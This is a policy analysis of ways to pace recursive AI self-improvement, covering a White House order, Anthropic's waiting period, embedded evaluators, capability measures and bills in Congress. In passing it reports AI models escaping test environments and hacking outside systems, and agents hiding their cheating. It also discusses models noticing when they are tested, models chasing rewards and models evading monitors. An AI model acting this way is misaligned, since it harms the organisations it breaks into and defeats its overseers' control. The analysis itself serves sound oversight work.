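That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the procedure. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model is good enough at cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can request this decision while still developing the model. They may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

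The White House went through the finished framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early August, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government has kept the detailed rules private, which has annoyed smaller developers.

A company can refuse to take part. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials who found a dangerous flaw could not use the order to block a release. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless sees "mandatory implications" in the order, which creates classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. If a model caused harm after its developer had skipped the review, the victims' lawyers would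 bring that up in a negligence case. Congress could also make the review compulsory, as some pending bills would.

Suppose the San Francisco company decides to release M4 to trusted partners on 1 March and gives the government access on 30 January. The company can use M4 to build M5 during those 30 days, while its customers wait. The government never sees M1, M2 or M3 unless the company volunteers them. If the company delays a release to take part, the review widens the gap between what it can use and what the public can use, without slowing the loop.

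The order's threshold has one advantage over California's because it depends on what a model can do, so training a model more efficiently does not exempt it. But it measures only cyber capability. A model that was excellent at designing experiments but mediocre at hacking would not meet the threshold, though in practice the two skills overlap because both depend heavily on coding.

The independence of the government's experts is also in doubt. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is an independent division of the Commerce Department that works on AI safety. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). If political staff can influence technical findings, people outside the administration will have little reason to trust a favourable result, and a developer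 that has fallen out with the president may doubt an unfavourable one.

### Supporters and critics of the voluntary approach

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start". The best argument for the accord is its speed. The companies are due to have auditors 93 days after signing, whereas New York's RAISE Act and the European Commission's enforcement powers each came with a delay of a year or more. Auditors inside a company may also see how it uses its models internally, which pre-release testing cannot show.

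Critics doubt that companies will act on what their own staff and auditors tell them. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord would also send such warnings to a board committee, which might have helped. But a board that shared the executives' view could ignore them too, and regulators might not find out.

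In May, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed an earlier White House plan for government oversight as a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*). Trump chose self-regulation instead five months later. The accord may well improve security and containment, which are also in the companies' interests. But it gives them no reason to slow down, so the critics are right about it as a means of pacing development.

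### Powers the president already has

A president who wanted to slow recursive self-improvement could not simply order a company to stop. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. An order against M1 would also need a statute to authorize it, and existing statutes are poorly suited to that.

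The main statute on economic emergencies covers threats that come wholly or largely from abroad, and lets the president control property in which a foreigner has an interest. M1 belongs to an American company and runs in the United States. The government might try to invoke the statute because a foreign investor holds a stake, but the company would have a strong case in court. Criminal law is also poorly suited, because building M2 on the company's own machines is not a crime. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecutors must generally prove that a person intended the break-in.

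Export controls have heavier penalties. Under the existing rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. If the Commerce Department put advanced training methods on the control list, many researchers would need licences to do their jobs. This would slow companies that employ many foreigners, whether or not they were running an RSI loop. The licence requirement would matter less as AI took over more of the research, so it would least affect the companies closest to full RSI.

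The government has more freedom as a customer. It could refuse to buy from any developer that uses a new model for AI research within, say, 60 days of finishing it. If the San Francisco company earned $100 million of its $2 billion revenue from federal contracts, it might well give up that 5% of its sales to keep a faster loop. Courts might also object to the condition. Several blocked President Biden's requirement that federal contractors have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19, finding that it went beyond his power over purchasing. It would be easier to defend a narrower condition, such as requiring the developer to disclose whether M1 wrote M4's safety tests, because flaws can pass from one model to the next and any buyer of M4 has a good reason to check for them.

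The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, contains two relevant powers, though most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. One lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before all others. Suppose a company uses 60,000 chips for research and 40,000 to serve customers, and the government places a priority order that needs 30,000. The company could take all 30,000 from the chips that serve customers, leaving the self-improvement loop untouched, and the act would protect it from customers who sued over broken contracts. An order large enough to reach the research chips would slow the loop, but the government would need a real defence use for that much computing, and a judge might recognise a pretext.

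The other power lets the government demand information about industries that matter to national defence. Biden's 2023 order on AI used it to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. Opponents argued that Congress had written the act to increase production, not to regulate software. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the act allowed the reporting requirement, and AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists the order as defunct.

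A new order could use a lower threshold, or one based on capability, since the act sets none. Officials could ask how much time passed before each model began work on its successor, how much computing power it used and who checked the results. The answers would give the government the kind of evidence that METR saw at Anthropic and the public did not, though they would not slow any developer down. The power to ask these questions has the clearest precedent of any that a president could use without Congress.

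## Anthropic's waiting period and the proposed legal speed limit

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Neither current law nor the White House accord sets a minimum wait. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Research continues with the older model during a wait, so on plausible assumptions a 14-day wait would delay the next model by only two to seven days, and a 90-day wait by 15 to 45.

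### Amodei's two essays

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would host embedded evaluators, who would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei regards this as the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because parts of such an agreement are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

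Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was about to sell shares. A leading company benefits when everyone keeps their present position, which is a good reason to have someone else set the limit, but not to reject a limit altogether.

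Amodei's November essay partly meets this objection, because he now asks for legislation. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises his five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
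2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and can block both releases and internal training.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside the company.
4. A company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of a model unless safety and security have improved to match.

Under such a law, the San Francisco company that never releases its models would have to assess M1 before training it and again before using it. Testers could stop the training of M2, and the company could not use M1 to work on M2 for two or three months. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, so California could keep SB 53 and add to it.

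Parekh believes Amodei is the first head of a frontier company to propose a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Amodei chose a waiting period because the self-improvement loop covers a wide range of activities, from routine data filtering to full RSI. Legislators have to draw a line between the two, and a waiting period would let them draw it largely by date, which is easier to check than the purpose of each task. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

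### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic's own wait is shorter and easier to change than the one Amodei wants in law.

| | Anthropic's wait | Proposed legal wait |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Models covered | Each model that advances the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities |
| Use ruled out | Research aimed at improving future models' capabilities | Enhancing the capabilities of future frontier models |
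| Who can change the length | Anthropic | A qualified agency, which could increase it substantially |

Safety and security staff may use the new model from the first day. This exception is necessary because one purpose of the wait is to let people test the model before it helps develop its successor.

The company has also moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic is using the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the internal numbers a thief would need to copy it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no safety or security incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if dissatisfied with its progress by January.

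This delay probably slows Anthropic more than the 14-day wait does. Pretraining takes a long time however good the researchers are, so a run that starts six weeks late should finish almost six weeks late. But the researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and may begin in January with a better plan than they had in November. They can also continue post-training their existing models.

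Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers to detect misuse. This protects the public from misuse but does not slow recursive self-improvement, because the company can still use the models itself. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account on a Chinese technology site, lists three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, scored 179.4. This gap between insiders and outsiders is likely to widen as the pause continues.

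### The embedded evaluators

On 15 October Anthropic began giving six evaluators from METR employee-like access, with company equipment, desks in its offices and the use of internal tools (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

Anthropic asks evaluators to be both expert and independent, and independence includes holding no shares in the company. Accenture's independence is open to question because it earns money by helping businesses deploy AI. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how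 they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stresses that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both accounts can be true, since METR published a redacted version of its finding on Anthropic's speed-up.

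Redaction should matter less for the waiting period. The public mainly needs to know whether anyone used the new model for capability research before the fifteenth day, and an evaluator can answer that without revealing how the model works. But six people cannot watch thousands of agents, so they would need reliable records of what each model did.

### How much time a wait gains

Suppose M1 makes research *s* times as fast as M0, the model the company used before it. During a wait of *w* days, M0 does the work that M1 would have done in w/s days. The wait therefore delays M2 by

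w − w/s = w × (1 − 1/s) days.

A 14-day wait delays research by seven days if M1 doubles the speed of research, but by little more than two days if M1 makes research only 1.2 times as fast, because M0 is then nearly as good. The table also multiplies the delay by six, to account for six generations of models.

| Wait | One generation, s = 1.2 | Six generations, s = 1.2 | One generation, s = 2 | Six generations, s = 2 |
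|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 14 days | 7 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 60 days | 30 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 90 days | 45 days | 270 days |

The lower value of *s* is probably more accurate at present. If four successive models had contributed equally to the doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic, each would have multiplied the pace by about 1.19. A value of 2 would fit an unusually large jump between models, or a later stage at which AI does more of the research.

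The delay to M2 also has an upper limit. Suppose M2 would take 60 days of research with M1 and 120 days with M0. With any wait of 120 days or longer, researchers using M0 finish M2 by the time they may use M1, so M2 is 60 days late. If M1 is only 1.2 times as fast as M0, M2 takes 72 days with M0 and the delay cannot exceed 12 days. A 90-day wait would then delay M2 by 12 days, not the 15 in the table.

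The ceiling falls as the loop speeds up, because each model takes less time to build than the last. Multiplying by six therefore overstates the effect of a long wait. To see by how much, suppose every new model needs the same amount of work as M2 and doubles the speed of research again. Without a wait, M2 takes 60 days, M3 takes 30, M4 takes 15, and so on. With a wait, the company starts using each model for research only when that model's waiting period ends, and until then it uses the best model already available.

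| Wait after each model | M7 is ready after | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 days | None |
| 14 days | 155 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 240 days | 122 days |
| 90 days | 278 days | 159 days |
| 270 days | 443 days | 324 days |

With a 90-day wait, the six new models together arrive 159 days late, well short of the 270 days that simple multiplication gives. The last row applies the AI Futures Project's suggested nine-month buffer and assumes M0 is already old enough to use. Only that row comes near the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

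The numbers in this example are invented, but a much more detailed model gives similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied Amodei's proposal to the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI take-off. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The results match so closely partly by luck, but also because in both cases research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

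These totals leave out the main argument for a wait, which is that it limits how many times a year one model can help build the next. If every model has to sit idle for 90 days, there can be at most about four generations a year, however clever the models become. With a 14-day wait, there can be 26. Without a wait, an unlimited number could in principle fit into the 120 days in the example. A wait therefore has the most effect when the loop runs fastest, which supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod. It would do little to slow the research of late 2026, but could prevent the most abrupt kind of explosion.

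### Which models have to wait?

Amodei's proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", and someone would have to define "significantly". Suppose a regulator set the threshold at five points above the company's previous best model on the capability index. Anthropic's unreleased September model scored 181.8, six points above the August one, so it would have to wait. The November model would be exempt because it scored only 4.5 points more, even though it is the company's strongest yet.

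A company could also plan its releases to avoid the wait. Ten new models, each 4.9 points better than the last, would add 49 points without triggering a waiting period. That is almost the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 127 on Anthropic's index, and its GPT-6.2 Astra, at 176.4. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had served a waiting period, so that small improvements added up. The November model would still avoid a wait under that rule, but a successor half a point better would not.

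The start of the wait needs a definition too. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but a developer can save a copy of a model halfway through reinforcement learning and use it while training continues. If M1 trains for four months and its half-finished versions generate data for M2, the wait begins after much of the loop has already run. A workable rule would cover every saved version that passes the capability line.

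The 14-day promise would bind only Anthropic, so if Anthropic sold a new model on the day it finished training, a rival could use the model for its own AI research the same day. Amodei's wording for the law avoids this because it limits how a model may be used, whoever uses it. That limit would be harder to enforce against customers than inside the company that trained the model.

### What counts as capability research?

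Much research improves both safety and capability. Suppose safety staff use M1 during the wait and discover that one of the company's reinforcement learning tasks rewards cheating. Fixing the task makes M2 more honest and better at real work. Anthropic's promise covers only research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so it would allow this work if the staff's aim was safety. A less scrupulous company could describe much of its ordinary research as safety work.

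Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use a stricter test for a different policy, a cap on the computing power that companies spend on capability research. They count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, whatever else it achieves. That includes experimenting with algorithms, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and running models internally to support any of these.

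The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that this definition would be the hardest to evade. But they exclude some safety research and product development, so that companies can use their remaining computing power to make models safer and outsiders can still get access to the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI.

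Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little computing power as negligible, which is sensible for a cap on compute but risky for a waiting period. A ten-minute conversation in which M1 suggests a better training method would use almost no compute but could save months. A waiting period therefore needs to be defined to cover advice as well as large experiments. Researchers would have to keep M1 out of their planning meetings, which is much harder to check than whether they used a large block of chip time.

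### How a breach would come to light

Dean and Larsen propose records that would help with this. A company would log every job on its chips, with the user, time, model and data. For models running inside the company, the log would also link to any AI research jobs they had launched. An auditor could then search for M1's name in entries dated before the end of its wait and follow the links to see whether it had worked on M2.

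Dean and Larsen do not think basic logging would be reliable against a company determined to cheat. Such a company could mislabel capability research as something else or run it on computers outside the audit. They argue that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, or 6,000 chips in a company with 100,000, even when the company was trying to deceive them. An excess of that size would be a modest breach of a cap on research compute, but 6,000 chips running the forbidden model might be enough to defeat a waiting period.

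Public information has far too little detail to serve instead. In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published a chart showing that the unreleased November model is the strongest the company now uses internally. The chart gives only the month. An outsider cannot tell from the chart when training ended, whether the new waiting period covered the model, or whether the staff using the model were doing safety work or capability research.

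Anthropic currently faces no obvious penalty beyond embarrassment if it breaks its promise. It could create one by writing the waiting period into its SB 53 safety framework, which California can enforce. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies' reports on compute also start in these frameworks, then move to a channel with heavier liability, such as financial disclosures.

### Measuring capability

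These rules all depend on knowing how capable a model is, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how to measure that. On 22 November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss from GPT-3.5 onwards and proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based partly on this measure. Each developer would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

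Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next, the loss is the average of −ln(p). A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, which is 2 in this case. Lower is better for both measures. Both also depend on the text being predicted, so OpenAI's figures, which it measured on its own code, are not comparable with Anthropic's.

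The advantages of Pachocki's measure are that it summarises broad ability in one number, does not hit a maximum as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who is unsure that it is exactly right for pacing but thinks it is much better than compute alone.

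Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss figures. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. That can be a lot, according to the figures for OpenAI's models that 机器之心 reproduces.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
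|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The same problem appears with Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which all had a loss of about 0.279 while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for low loss. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train partly on a different objective, and still get an equally good product after reinforcement learning. To get a worse score on a broad capability test, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor is more likely to catch that lie than a manipulated loss.

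Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. He thinks this is more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated alignment tests, where lower is better, its four newest models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, with the larger models doing better. Kaplan acknowledges that this is weak evidence. It covers only four models, and the best of them, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. OpenAI worries instead that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that risk but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

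The case against relying on loss alone is convincing, mainly because of o3 and GPT-4.5. However, Anthropic's index is not a neutral replacement, because Anthropic calculates it and tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public one. Kaplan proposes combining loss as an early warning, a capability index after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI speeds up research and how much people still take part. An outside body would have to calculate these measures before a law could depend on them.

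A waiting period makes the problem somewhat easier, because it can begin before anyone knows whether a new model is better than the last. A regulator could impose the wait on every new large model by default, and let the developer end it early by showing that the model is no better. The developer, which knows the model best, would then have a reason to measure it quickly.

Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish agree that training compute is a poor substitute for these measures. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations on any single run. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that the rules didn't cover the Hugging Face incident because they relied on that threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, the figure the EU already uses.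 McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most because he believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals.

### Other kinds of buffer

A cap on research compute could slow a company more than a waiting period does. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, pacing cuts capability research from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, which leaves it about 30% of its former compute. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, research runs at 55% of its former speed, and a model that would have taken 60 days takes 109, a delay of 49 days. If the pace rises in direct proportion to compute, the model takes 198 days, a delay of 138. A 90-day wait delays the same model by at most 45 days when *s* is 2.

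The cap can slow research more than a wait can, because it applies to research done with the old model as well as the new one. But the cap is set as a share of a company's computing power, so a company that doubles its stock of chips can also double the computing power it uses for research. The cap also restricts ordinary, low-risk research, while a wait applies only to the newest model. The company may mind the cap less than one would expect, since it can sell the computing power it takes away from research.

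Legislators could instead require human approval at set points in the loop. If building a model involves 20 major decisions, one after another, and a qualified person must spend two working days on each, approval adds 40 working days per model, however fast AI gets. But reviewers may simply sign what the AI gives them. If M1 writes both the proposal and the summary that the reviewer reads, the approval slows development but gives people little extra control over it.

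Staged internal deployment would introduce a new model gradually. For example, only safety staff might use M1 for the first 14 days, a tenth of the research could use it for the next 30, and everyone could use it after that. If M1 doubles the speed of research, this delays M2 by 20.5 days, compared with 22 days for a complete 44-day wait. Staging therefore gives up only 1.5 days of delay, and it lets the company see how M1 behaves in real research while it can still limit the damage. It needs closer monitoring than a complete ban, because auditors have to measure how much of the research uses M1 rather than just check that none does.

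The AI Futures Project would prefer to regulate risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Each company could choose the cheapest way to stay under that limit. A monthly risk of 1% adds up to about 11% over a year, which few voters would accept. The group admits that the policy needs more preparation than the others and may be hard to carry out competently. No assessor can yet distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of 0.1% or 5%.

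### Is 14 days a first step?

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Häggström gave one of the harshest responses. He assumes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. A 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days, so he concludes that Anthropic is offering the world less than three extra months.

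Häggström's figure is deliberately generous to Anthropic. It assumes that no progress happens during the wait, but Anthropic's researchers will continue working with the previous model. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the 84 days gained shrink to 42, and if it increases the speed by a fifth, they shrink to 14. His objection is therefore correct about the time gained, and even understated.

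Amodei calls the 14-day wait a "first small step" and an experiment, and does not claim that it is long enough. Anthropic may lengthen it. The experiment could be worth running even if it gained no time, because it would show whether staff can separate safety work from capability research, how often they need exceptions, and what Anthropic gives up by waiting. Other developers and legislators would benefit from the results only if Anthropic or its evaluators publish them.

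Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei makes the longer wait depend on what others do. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that. Amodei replies in effect that a company that falls behind loses its influence over the industry. He calls his strategy for keeping that influence a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread because recruits and customers ask for them. He admits that it works best for the company in front, and that staying in front speeds up the whole field.

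Other developers have so far done less. The closest parallel is OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning in the summer, but that was a response to a security incident. Pachocki's proposed common limits would amount to a conditional pause if companies adopted them, but the proposal alone does not slow development. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap.

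Anthropic could probably tolerate a wait longer than 14 days without a law. By the formula above, a 60-day wait would delay each new model by between 10 and 30 days. Anthropic has just accepted a delay of at least 42 days to its next pretraining run, which Amodei called "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh. But the pretraining delay happens once, while a 60-day wait would recur with every model. Over six generations, it could delay Anthropic by up to 180 days in total, enough to lose the lead if nobody else waits.

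## Bills before the US Congress: a ban, licences and powers to block

A federal law could make every American developer pause at the same time, so no company would lose its lead by pausing first. Members of Congress published several bills on frontier AI in the second half of 2026, but neither chamber has passed one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose banning superintelligence outright. Three other proposals would let a regulator block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and how much research AI does without people.

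### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if it equals or surpasses "human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or "can easily be modified" to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system, with no end date.

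The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department is running and has set safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Anyone who tried to violate or get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which the technology news site MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. That would change the incentives in the game between Alpha and Beta. If a developer worth $200 billion expects to gain $5 billion by racing, a 2.5% chance of dissolution would cancel the expected gain. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too small to affect the decision.

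Sanders justifies the bill partly by citing the summer's incidents, the best known of which was the Hugging Face attack. MeriTalk reports that Claude models also reached the internet from the test environments of outside companies and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after a similar mistake in setting up a test. Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

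### At which model would a developer break the law?

The San Francisco company's model M1 builds M2, which builds M3, and so on. Suppose the new department tests each model on 100 kinds of intellectual work and gets these invented results.

| Model | Matches a typical professional in | Matches the best experts in |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 70 kinds of work | 10 |
| M2 | 85 | 35 |
| M3 | 95 | 65 |
| M4 | 99 | 92 |

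If "human cognitive performance" means the performance of a typical professional, and two thirds of the tests count as a broad enough range, M1 is already illegal. If it means the performance of the best experts, and the range must cover nine tenths of the tests, M4 is the first illegal model. The company and a prosecutor could therefore disagree in good faith, by three generations, about which model is the first illegal one. This could happen soon, because on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said that the company's new model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common term for AI that equals people in most intellectual work, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

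The company might also find out too late that M4 is illegal. Because the bill bans development, M4 could break the law as soon as training produced the forbidden abilities, before anyone had tested for them. Developers cannot fully predict whether this will happen, because reinforcement learning can add so much ability late in training. If M4 turned out more capable than expected, its makers would probably not be guilty of an attempt, which normally requires intent, but they would own a model that they could not lawfully use and that the department was supposed to destroy. The second definition is even harder to test, because it would be unsafe to let a model try to disempower humanity in order to learn whether it could.

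The words "easily be modified" are also hard to apply. Suppose M2 passes every test in March, and in June a researcher finds that an easy change to its tools makes it superhuman. M2 would then have met the definition all along. In a fast loop, a prosecutor could also argue that if M3 can turn itself into M4 in two weeks without human help, M3 is already superintelligence. The company would reply that M4 is a separate network, not a modified M3. If the prosecutor won, the ban would apply to the first model able to complete the loop alone, which would come close to banning full RSI.

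One part of the bill does concern self-improvement. Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these would include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. A narrow reading of self-modification would exclude the ordinary loop, because M1 does not modify itself when it writes the training code for M2. On a broad reading, the ban would cover any agent that can rewrite its own tools and instructions, as many coding agents can. The capacity to deceive is already common too. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face attack, so a strict reading could outlaw models that companies already have.

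The pause would be much easier to apply, because the company would break the law as soon as it started to train M2 during the pause, however capable M2 turned out to be. This works only if the law defines "advanced AI" in a way that a developer can check in advance, such as by a compute threshold, and the sponsors' summary gives no such definition. After the pause, the department's review of development plans could establish whether a training run was allowed before the company spent money on it. The department could also use the review to reject a plan in which M1 does all the research.

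### Three bills with a regulator

The other main proposals differ most in whether the regulator acts before a company uses a model internally or only before it sells it. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July as H.R. 9925.

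In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found that all three bills have the same basic structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the testing of advanced models, the government could block dangerous ones, and states could keep their own stricter laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The new regulator | The regulator sets standards and the commerce secretary can block models | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
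| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | Licensed private verifiers |
| What triggers review | A planned release | A planned release or internal deployment | Training compute, revenue and spending (July text) |
| Internal use | Approval applies to release | Testing before use | Risk reports (July text) |
| RSI | No specific limit | Limits on growth and on automation | No specific limit |
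| What the government may block | Release without approval | Unacceptably dangerous releases, and more in an emergency | Development or deployment, if catastrophe is imminent (July text) |

The MONITOR Act would turn the government's present voluntary review into a licence, so a company could not release a model until it was approved. If the agency did nothing, the model could not be released, whereas under a power to block, it could. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, noted that this difference can easily disappear. It examined an earlier proposal for compulsory testing that let developers release a model if the tests were not finished by a deadline. Under such a rule, a model could be released before testing was complete if the agency had too few staff to finish on time.

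Like the voluntary review, a licence for release would do little to slow recursive self-improvement, because the San Francisco company could keep using its models internally while it waited for approval to sell M4. It might even decide to sell fewer models. Schiff is also interested in what happens inside companies, and called independent monitors there "one of the most promising suggestions" in Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. But monitoring alone would not give anyone the power to stop the loop.

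The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes three tiers in the July version. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish reports on its models and report incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, a licensed verifier would judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are adequate, while the others would only need to show that they follow a framework they chose themselves.

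Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If the San Francisco company hid its loop for 60 days, a single continuing violation could cost it $60 million, or 3% of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is the same percentage. As in California, a company that kept every model below 10^26 operations would owe nothing.

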